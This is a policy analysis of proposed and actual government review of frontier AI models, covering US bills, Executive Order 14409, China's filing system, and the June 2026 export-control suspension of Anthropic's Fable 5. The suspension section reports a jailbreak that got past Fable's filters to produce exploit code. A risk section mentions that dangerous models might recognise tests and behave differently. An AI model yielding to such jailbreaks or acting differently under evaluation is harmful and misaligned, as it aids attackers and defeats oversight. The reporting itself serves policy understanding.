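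Anthropic goes further than OpenAI on enforcement. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Amodei's plan as an FAA for AI, with power to block a release from the first day. Anthropic's own framework is more tentative, since it sets out a range of options and says that governments could begin with a lighter system. The developer would test its model for the four dangers that Amodei lists, and an independent evaluator would regularly review its risk reports. A government agency could then act on any of four grounds:

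- the developer had not completed or published the required reports or evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the company corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. It would not have to approve each model in advance. In one version, it also could not act on its own assessment of the risk, so if the developer and a qualified evaluator both underestimated a danger, officials who disagreed would have no grounds to stop the model. This protects companies from political interference but makes the choice of evaluator critical. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones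 to developers at random.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wants a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American stockbrokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. AI companies would supply most of the computing power and technical staff, and independent experts and open-source representatives would sit on the board, according to SiliconANGLE. Companies would at first submit models for testing voluntarily. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) gives the period as up to 30 days before release, which would limit delays for companies, while Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) gives it as at least 30, which would keep testers from being rushed. Once the tests had proved effective, the government could make them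 compulsory for any model distributed in the United States.

A body funded by the whole industry would depend less on any single company than an auditor hired by that company would. But FINRA is powerful because brokers generally cannot do business with the public unless they belong to it. A voluntary AI body would have no such power over a developer that disliked its findings. Hassabis wanted the AI body to open before the end of 2026, and the White House reviewed a similar proposal in July, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The accord that Google and five other companies signed in September relies instead on auditors that each company chooses.

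| Proposal | Who tests | Time before release | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | No fixed period | Nobody, if the company takes part |
| Secure AI Act | NSA | At least 21 days | Nobody |
| OpenAI | CAISI | A limit that Congress would set | Nobody |
| Anthropic | The developer, with review by an independent evaluator | No fixed period | An agency or a court, on four grounds |
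| Hassabis | Industry-funded body | About 30 days | Nobody at first; testing could later become a condition of US distribution |

### Executive Order 14409

The only federal review system is voluntary. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on government review of AI models, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, he had postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns about American competitiveness, and the final order cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

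The director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies and banks can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their systems before criminals can use it. The order applies only to cyber risks, so it would not cover a model that could help design a biological virus but had only mediocre hacking abilities.

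The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or clearance. However, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that a company that does not take part could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner. The disclaimer leaves the government's other legal powers intact, including the export controls that it used against Anthropic later in June.

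Officials had until 1 August to work out the details. The White House said they had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August the White House reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others and had no plan to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI has since submitted its Astra model for review. But participants do not have to publish the results or even say they took part (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

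The non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies in September to obtain the framework and the names of participants (TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The administration reached an agreement with the group that month but then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

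The White House says some of the tests involve national security. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. That reason does not apply to the review procedure. The FAA publishes the rules an aircraft must meet, and the government could likewise publish how long reviews take, what happens when a model does badly and how a company can object. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the order has made any model safer or delayed any release.

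The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other weaknesses in the order. Major developers may decline to take part, 30 days may be too short to find the risks, and the order provides no new money. Gathering sensitive details of the most advanced models on government computers would also give foreign spies an attractive target.

### Queues and the budget for testing

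CAISI would need far more capacity to run a compulsory system. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, while *Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026) gives $15 million. A $10 million budget would cover 25 evaluators at the $400,000 that Karpf says Anthropic offers for entry-level jobs, with nothing left for computers.

Suppose that CAISI had only enough budget to finish two reviews a month, and developers submitted three models a month. After six months, six models would be waiting, and the next one submitted would wait three months for its review to begin. Under a strict approval rule, developers could not sell their models during that wait. Under OpenAI's rule, which has a 30-day deadline, they would release about a third of their models without a completed review.

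Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year. Fees could raise that. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a typical new drug application, and it can waive the fee for a small company's first application. A fee of $5 million per model on 20 frontier models a year would bring in $100 million, and the fee would be trivial for companies that spend billions on research.

CAISI also has problems that money would not solve. The administration hired and fired a director within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the centre has stopped publishing its research. Former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think reporting to the White House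 could bring the centre more influence and funding, but it would also make a refusal to approve a model look political, even if the evidence justified it.

### Tests that miss dangers

A regulator can make two kinds of mistake, approving a dangerous model or blocking a harmless one. Suppose companies submit 40 models a year, of which two are dangerous. The tests catch 80% of dangerous models but wrongly fail 10% of safe ones. On average, officials would stop 1.6 dangerous models and 3.8 harmless ones each year. The chance that at least one dangerous model got through would still be 36% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), whereas without review both would get through.

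On these invented figures, imperfect tests may be worth having if companies can quickly appeal against a mistaken refusal. The figures are also based on the assumption that a model behaves in the test as it will in use. If dangerous models are better at recognising tests, 80% is too optimistic. Customers may also take an official approval as a reason to drop their own precautions. Daniel Ho, a Stanford legal scholar quoted in Biometric Update, therefore wants to combine testing before release with reports of harm afterwards.

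### The advantage to large firms

Delay costs a new company more than an established one. If a start-up spends $10 million a month and has only one model, it will spend $30 million during a three-month queue before it can sell anything. OpenAI and Google can keep selling older models while they wait. Khan compares the reviews to a tollbooth that start-ups meet just as they enter the frontier.

Anthropic's proposal reduces this problem by covering only developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The start-up in the example spends too little to be covered.

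Secrecy about the review framework gives large AI companies a further advantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that these companies have seen the White House framework, while open-source developers have largely been left out. Developers who haven't seen the rules can't prepare for them during training and may learn what they require only when a model is ready. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* adds that compulsory American reviews could shut cheap Chinese open models out of the US market, which would also benefit the large American firms.

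### Third Way and the Center for Data Innovation

Mike Sexton, writing for the centre-left think tank Third Way, argues for compulsory vetting. He says the government already has a veto and uses it badly. It issued the export-control order of June 2026 after a report that another company had found a way around one Anthropic model's safeguards, not after a systematic comparison with rival models. Sexton doubts that it would have treated OpenAI the same way. He wants a law that applies the same review to every frontier developer, requires the government to give its reasons publicly where possible, and ensures that refusals expire or can be reversed.

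Sexton suggests two options for who would decide whether a model can be released. CAISI could decide, which would give the reviewers easier access to classified information but expose them to pressure from the White House. Licensed private auditors might be quicker and less political, but the companies would pay them. Like ARI, Sexton criticises the FRONTIER Act for not requiring such a decision before release.

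Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, thinks approval would make the politics worse because companies would compete for officials' favour and a government in a dispute with a developer could hold up the developer's next product. He would rather give CAISI more money for voluntary testing and repair the insecure software that criminals already exploit without advanced AI.

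The June order supports part of each argument. It shows that refusing to create a licensing system did not prevent political interference, as Sexton says. But an approval power would give officials a chance to interfere with every major release, whereas they have only occasionally used export controls against released models. Sexton's case therefore depends on his safeguards, and a bill that created the veto without them would deserve Castro's criticism.

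Castro also argues that foreign open-weight models would remain available online whatever American regulators decided. This seriously limits any national system, but a delay can still be useful. If a similar foreign model appeared six months after regulators blocked an American one, software companies would have had six months to repair the flaws the models could find. The case for delay is weaker for biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine may take much longer. Delay also helps only if somebody gives defenders early access, as Sexton proposes and the executive order allows.

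### Constitutional limits

Castro compares AI models to publications, which raises a legal problem that aircraft and drug regulators don't have. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission before publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government said publication would damage national security.

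It is unclear how far this protection extends to AI models. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that the government could not require a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban concerned what the program did. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads for their ideas, which makes them more like the DVD program, though the text a model writes is closer to ordinary speech.

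A government would therefore have a much better case for blocking a model over its ability to break into hospital computers than for blocking it over "disinformation". A law limited to a few measurable dangers would also be safer in court than one that required officials to decide whether a model was good for society.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must act quickly and go to court itself to justify a ban, and that the court must rule promptly. One of Anthropic's options would similarly require the agency to sue before imposing a remedy, and any emergency restriction would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. An open-ended review like the FDA's, in which the applicant waits until officials are satisfied, would be much harder to defend if a court treated the model as speech.

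A president would also need authority from Congress to make review compulsory. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills on his own authority, and a compulsory review created by executive order would face a similar challenge unless an existing statute supported it. Hassett said in May that the White House was studying such an order. A statute such as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would avoid that problem but could still be challenged under the First Amendment. The bill's ban on releasing open-weight models without taking part in the programme would be an obvious target, because putting weights online for anyone to study looks more like publication than selling access to a closed model does.

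## China's filing system for public AI services

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to clear a government review before offering generative AI to the public. The Chinese name for the procedure, *beian*, means putting something on record and is usually translated as "filing". No other country runs such a review on this scale. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, had listed 1,245 services by the end of October 2026, including 133 added in the previous two months, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

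### Three procedures

Algorithm filing began in 2022 and covers software that recommends, ranks or generates content. A fuller review of generative AI services followed a year later. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the combination "dual filing" because a chatbot's provider files the algorithm with the central CAC and the service with a provincial office. Products built on a model that has already passed the fuller review go through a lighter registration.

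| Procedure | What it covers | Who handles it | Official count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Algorithms that recommend, rank, filter or generate content | Central CAC | 5,822 algorithms (November 2025) |
| Generative AI service filing | Services that run on the company's own model, or on one that nobody has filed | Provincial CAC office, then the national list | 1,245 services (October 2026) |
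| Registration | Products that call a filed model | Local CAC office | 955 products (October 2026) |

The algorithm count comes from *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), which found that 76% of the organisations on that list had filed only one algorithm. Some may have filed to get subsidies, which Shenzhen offers at up to 1 million yuan per algorithm. The service count has grown quickly from 64 in December 2023 (Cui, 2025), but it is not a count of models or companies.

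Suppose an online school in Chengdu wants to use a chatbot. If only its teachers use the chatbot, the school doesn't have to file anything, because the rules cover services to the public. If it connects its pupils' app to a filed model, it must register the app with the local office. If it downloads an unfiled open-weight model and runs it for pupils on its own servers, it needs the full review.

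It is unclear whether a school that retrains a filed model on its own lessons needs a full review. According to Mondaq's legal guide *企业AI备案了吗？*, adding instructions or a document library normally requires only registration. Changing the model's weights may require the full review, but no published rule specifies how much change triggers it.

### The review, step by step

The law requires filing for services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization". It doesn't define either phrase, and in practice officials require filing for every AI service open to the public. Research and internal use are exempt. A Chinese developer could therefore train a very dangerous model and use it to build the next one without filing anything.

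According to Pi and colleagues, the applicant first assembles a business licence, identity papers for the legal representative and the person responsible for the algorithm, a signed promise to comply and a security self-assessment. For a large model, it adds its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

It then tests the model and the training data. The benchmark is a national standard, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators use it to judge applications. It lists 31 risks, from subversion to breach of privacy, and sets these minimum requirements:

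| Test | Question bank | Sample tested | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 2,000 | 1,000 marked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data of each type, such as text or images | None | 4,000 items checked by people and 10% of the data by software | 96% clean by hand, 98% by software |

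The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly.

The 90% mark is an average over all the risks, so a model can fail completely on one of them and still pass. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern a particular risk, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 25. A model that answered all 25 unacceptably and everything else well would score 97.5%. An average may be good enough for insults or factual errors, but it would be a poor test for weapons instructions, where one correct answer could cause a disaster.

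Officials at the provincial office then question the company, test the service and ask for corrections, often over several rounds, before the service joins the national list. Pi and colleagues could not establish how thoroughly the officials check the technical documents, or whether the officials have the capacity to do so.

The 2022 rules give officials 30 working days to process a complete algorithm filing. The 2023 measures on generative AI set no deadline for the fuller review, so a company can't plan a launch date with confidence. Apple's AI features reached American iPhones in October 2024, but Chinese regulators did not clear them for iPhones until July 2026 or for tablets and laptops until November, as *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026) reports. Apple also had to find a Chinese partner and train a model for the market, which explains much of the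 delay.

After approval, the provider must display the model's name and filing number and report changes to its filed information within ten working days.

### Enforcement

A company that skips the procedure risks a blocked launch, a forced takedown, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal charges against the people responsible. Some app stores now refuse new AI apps without a filing number. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign that first targeted unfiled and unregistered models. Mondaq reports that officials acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents in the first phase. That figure also includes products with other faults, such as missing labels on AI-generated content, so it does not show how many companies evaded the review.

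China's Ministry of Public Security has inspected services that had already completed filing or registration. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题* summarises the results, which the ministry published on 6 December. More than 60% of the inspected companies had problems with the source, labelling or use of their training data. One leading developer had left the vetting and training of its data labellers entirely to a contractor and knew nothing about either. The ministry may have chosen companies it already suspected, in which case the industry-wide share would be lower.

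Even so, the national standard requires companies to train and assess their labellers, so either the review missed that developer's failure to do so or the developer let its standards slip afterwards. The ministry warned companies that filing is an entry procedure and does not prove that a service is safe. It also found that most of them concentrated on reducing wrong output from their models and had little verifiable control over how data moved or what happened to the output. The filing tests encourage this focus because most of them measure a model's output.

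### How a record became a permission

The 2022 rules gave a company ten working days after launching a service to file its algorithm. Officials learned which algorithms the big platforms were using, and the platforms kept operating. The 2023 measures added a security assessment for generative AI and referred to the same filing procedure, but did not create a new licence.

Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, writes in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026) that regulators then began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and politics. Loesel adds that the filing number then became a condition for listing in app stores. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the face-to-face consultations that now make up much of the review, so officials seem to have built part of the system through practice.

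Loesel, like Sacks, expects an American review to grow in the same way, and China is the best real example of that danger. But the comparison has limits. If a New York official refused a developer's registration because of its chatbot's opinions, the developer could challenge the legal basis for the refusal in court. A Chinese company would be much less likely to win such a case against the CAC. A voluntary American review with unpublished rules would be closer to the Chinese pattern, because a company would struggle to prove that officials had exceeded those rules.

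### Political content and physical danger

The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values", nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights. The last two concern whether answers are accurate and useful in sensitive services such as medicine.

Three of the eight risks in the first group are plainly political: inciting subversion of the state, harming national security or the national image, and undermining national unity. The others include terrorism, pornography and false information, which many democracies also restrict to some extent. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each risk in the first two groups, so at least 150 of the 2,000 questions cover the three political risks and at least 400 cover the "core values" group as a whole. The company can distribute 870 questions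 as it likes, and one that wants approval will probably add more on the topics that worry officials.

To pass, a model must answer some political questions, because the bank of questions it should answer has to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. Developers therefore have to train the model to give acceptable answers, which is a more demanding form of censorship than making it refuse.

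None of the 31 risks names biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. Some answers about weapons would presumably fail under terrorism or national security, but a company could meet the requirements without asking the model any questions about pathogens. An earlier version, SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), had one sentence telling companies to pay attention to malware, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that might deceive people or copy itself. The 2025 standard dropped that sentence. It does require companies to check a model for hidden backdoors and watch for attacks on it, which protects the service but doesn't measure how much the model could help criminals.

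### The British register

Britain also has a compulsory algorithm register, but it covers the government's own tools. Pi and colleagues used laws, official guidance and application forms to compare the two registers' aims, legal basis, coverage and required information, and how each government publishes and updates that information. They then analysed the published entries. Their method shows how the registers are supposed to work, but they did not try to measure whether either one reduces harm.

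The British register applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with people directly. It had fewer than ten entries in 2022 and about 80 by 2025, after the government made registration compulsory for central departments in February 2024. No outside official checks the entries, and a department that fails to register a tool can still use it.

Anyone can search the British system and read about a tool's data, purpose, risks and human oversight, while the CAC publishes Word files with little more than each algorithm's name, owner, purpose and number. But British entries can go out of date without anyone correcting them. In 2022, two police forces registered a tool for predicting domestic abuse, listed its 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before using it. By 2025 they had neither added the assessment nor recorded that the project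 was on hold. A House of Lords committee has recommended regular reviews of entries and some penalty for missing ones.

### What supporters and critics conclude

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment uses China to argue that a country can regulate AI without losing the AI race. He accepts that the tests delayed some early launches and drove some companies out of generative AI. But Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It’s also keeping it in line* cites Stanford's count of 35 notable Chinese models in 2025, against 59 American ones, and a July 2026 estimate that Chinese models are only months behind.

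This is good evidence against the claim that any compulsory review would cripple an AI industry, but weaker evidence about strict safety testing. China's review delays the public launch of a service but not the training or internal use of a model, so research can continue while a company waits for approval. Chinese companies also face little competition at home from American chatbots. Nobody knows how close to the frontier they would be without the rules.

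Critics such as Loesel object mainly to the state's veto over what AI products may tell people, and the test questions support them on this. Officials cleared more than two services a day in September and October, which answers the objection about queues. But the tests they used rely heavily on the company's own work, and a serious search for dangerous abilities would take longer.

### The legislation announced in November 2026

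On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, said the government would speed up AI legislation and write safety standards covering models from development to use. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* describes the planned standards as among the most comprehensive yet aimed at loss of control. The rules would also cover data and computing power. Developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and security flaws, but they would get transition periods and could test products under relaxed rules in sector-specific trials.

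Standards for development could cover training and internal use, which are exempt from filing. That will depend on how the standards are drafted and on whether officials test for loss of control or only ask companies to describe their precautions. A vice minister of justice had already named comprehensive AI legislation as a priority for 2026, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).

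The government is also extending its control to releases abroad. In October it proposed export restrictions on some AI models. Online access would be exempt even when a restricted model powers the service, so the proposal would affect downloads most. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) reports that the two companies have completed the procedures for publishing their models' weights and authorising their use overseas.

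## Orders to suspend a model

China's proposed export restrictions would exempt online access to AI models. In June 2026, by contrast, the US government used export controls to block online access to two models, although the weights had never left the developer's control. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), this was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Bills now before Congress would create a power specifically for suspending models, and the June case is the best evidence of what that power would need.

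### The June order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for the general public and had filters that blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos had fewer filters and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for finding and repairing weaknesses in software.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. An administration official said the government tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

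At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick warned of "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed. He cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, but did not say what for.

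In theory, Americans could keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. If an American hospital shares one account among 300 staff, Anthropic may know the hospital's billing address but not who is typing. Answering even one question from a Canadian nurse on a work visa could have broken the order. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone that evening.

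The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaws the model found as minor and already known. The company later tested other models on the same tasks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model tested could write the same demonstration, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5.

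Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders with access to the same models and the Amazon report could check it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "was based on our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department's evaluations came from CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong, which would mean the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards on a product it had taken off the market.

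The order also didn't fit the danger. Export law regulates who receives a product, but the jailbreak would have worked for anyone, including an American criminal. The people who use such models to defend computer networks lost access to them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions within two days.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, including their foreign employees. Mythos was the model with fewer safeguards, but it was restored first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements again (Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026)).

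He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, as well as staff and computing power for testing.

Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government had no proportionate remedy. The fact that a better filter eventually dealt with the problem supports this. An order to block the technique within a few days, with a shutdown only if Anthropic failed, might have achieved the same result without the 18-day loss of service.

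### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models openly on 26 June. It showed them to the government first, and the government asked it to start with a small group of partners whose names OpenAI had shared with officials. OpenAI agreed, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

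The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks the threat of another export order has turned a voluntary review into a licence. OpenAI had its own reasons to cooperate, so its decision alone doesn't prove this. Kessler gave stronger evidence when he told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

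A request is also harder to challenge than an order. Anthropic could have asked a court to examine Lutnick's letter, but OpenAI had only agreed to a request, so it had no order to challenge.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Suppose an engineer in Lyon asks Fable to check some code. The question goes to a server in Virginia, where the model produces an answer that is sent back to France. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things that the government might treat as the export.

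The weights fit most easily into export law, since they are the technology itself. But they stayed in Virginia, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.

The model's answer did cross the border. The export regulations cover information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so an answer explaining how to build controlled attack software might be covered, but most answers plainly would not be. Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models as a whole, without singling out any category of answer.

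The order therefore depends on the third possibility, that letting the engineer use the model was an export. But the Commerce Department's export bureau advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that all three opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. The House also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

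Foreign users inside the United States raise a further difficulty. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there counts as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a release has to reveal the technology, and that the bureau said in 2016 that potential access is not enough. Fable's users see only its replies, so giving them access may not count as a release.

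The government's best answer is distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. With enough access, the rival could eventually copy much of what the model can do. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this with great effort, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. The risk of distillation would in any case justify a limit on bulk questioning much more easily than a ban on one engineer in Lyon.

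Lutnick's legal grounds were also awkward. One of the two provisions he cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but he applied it to every foreigner. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technologies. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the public notice and interagency process in that law (Members of Congress' *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler later said there had been no interagency review. In his view the law did not require one, because Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence.

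Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible on 15 June, before the text of the letter was public. The text makes the government's case look weaker, because Lutnick relied on a military intelligence rule and controlled the models themselves rather than particular dangerous answers. A judge might still have deferred to the government on national security.

No judge has decided the question. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June, asking the court to cancel the order. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the dispute was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)). The company dropped the case after access returned. The government can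 therefore try the same legal theory again, and if it lifts the next order within a few weeks, the next lawsuit may also end without a ruling.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would replace this improvisation with a procedure. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's usual definition of catastrophic risk applies, and "imminent" means present or impending.

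The secretary would begin with a provisional order. The secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step by explaining in writing why there was no time. If the developer took the full ten days allowed to request a hearing, the process would run as follows.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
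| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the secretary to decide, 30 days after the request |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the secretary has issued a final order |
| About 135 | A final order issued just before day 45 lapses unless the secretary renews it |

A developer that applied sooner could shorten the process, because a provisional order also lapses seven days after the decision on the hearing. If the developer applied on day 1, the secretary would have to decide by day 31, and the provisional order would end by day 38. The secretary would gain nothing by missing the deadline, since a final order requires a decision first, and the secretary could not issue a second provisional order on substantially the same facts.

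A final order would last up to 90 days. The secretary could renew it any number of times, but would have to make a new written finding each time, based on current facts. The developer could apply at any time for the order to end, and the secretary would have 14 days to reply.

At the hearing, the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer all the information behind it. Anthropic got neither protection in June. But the section does not define adequate evidence. The secretary could also appoint the official who runs the hearing, so the Commerce Department would in effect be judging its own decision.

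The department would also have some control over the technical standard. The secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final order if the department has published methods for judging the danger. Nothing in the section requires the department to publish any, so a secretary who wanted more freedom could choose not to.

No court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, with a narrow exception for constitutional challenges. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have ten days to set a timetable. The order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. The judge would ask whether the secretary had acted lawfully and reasonably, not whether the judge would have made the same decision.

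The June shutdown lasted 18 days, all of which would have fallen within the period without court review. A company in Legion's position would have had to wait for a final order that never came. The exception for constitutional challenges covers claims that the section itself, or the secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. It is unclear whether a developer could use the exception to argue that a lawful power had been used to punish it.

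Section 8 of the bill would limit the government's older powers only when the reason for acting is an imminent catastrophic risk. In that case, it would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model, and a developer could sue over an action that bypassed it. Lutnick's June letter relied on foreign military intelligence, not on an imminent catastrophe, so a future secretary could send the same letter and argue that section 8 did not apply. Congress could close this gap by extending section 8 to any order that suspends a model because of its capabilities, whatever reason the government gives.

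A company that broke an emergency order could be fined up to $10 million a day. That is about 6% of Anthropic's daily revenue at the rate Kahn reported, so a company might accept the fine to keep a very profitable model running. Amodei would tie penalties to a company's worldwide revenue and raise them for repeated violations. The FRONTIER Act's criminal penalties would probably worry executives more, since anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

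### Anthropic's draft bill and the AI Kill Switch Act

Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the text in October. Under the bill, the government could block a model that presented an imminent risk of harm on about the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the main difference from the FRONTIER Act is that the government would first have to prove its case to a court, so a cabinet secretary could not suspend a model alone.

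The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the secretary of homeland security decide whether to order a model's suspension, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. It would cover companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue and, generally, models that cost at least $100 million in computing to develop. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $20 million a day.

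| Power | Who decides | Main grounds |
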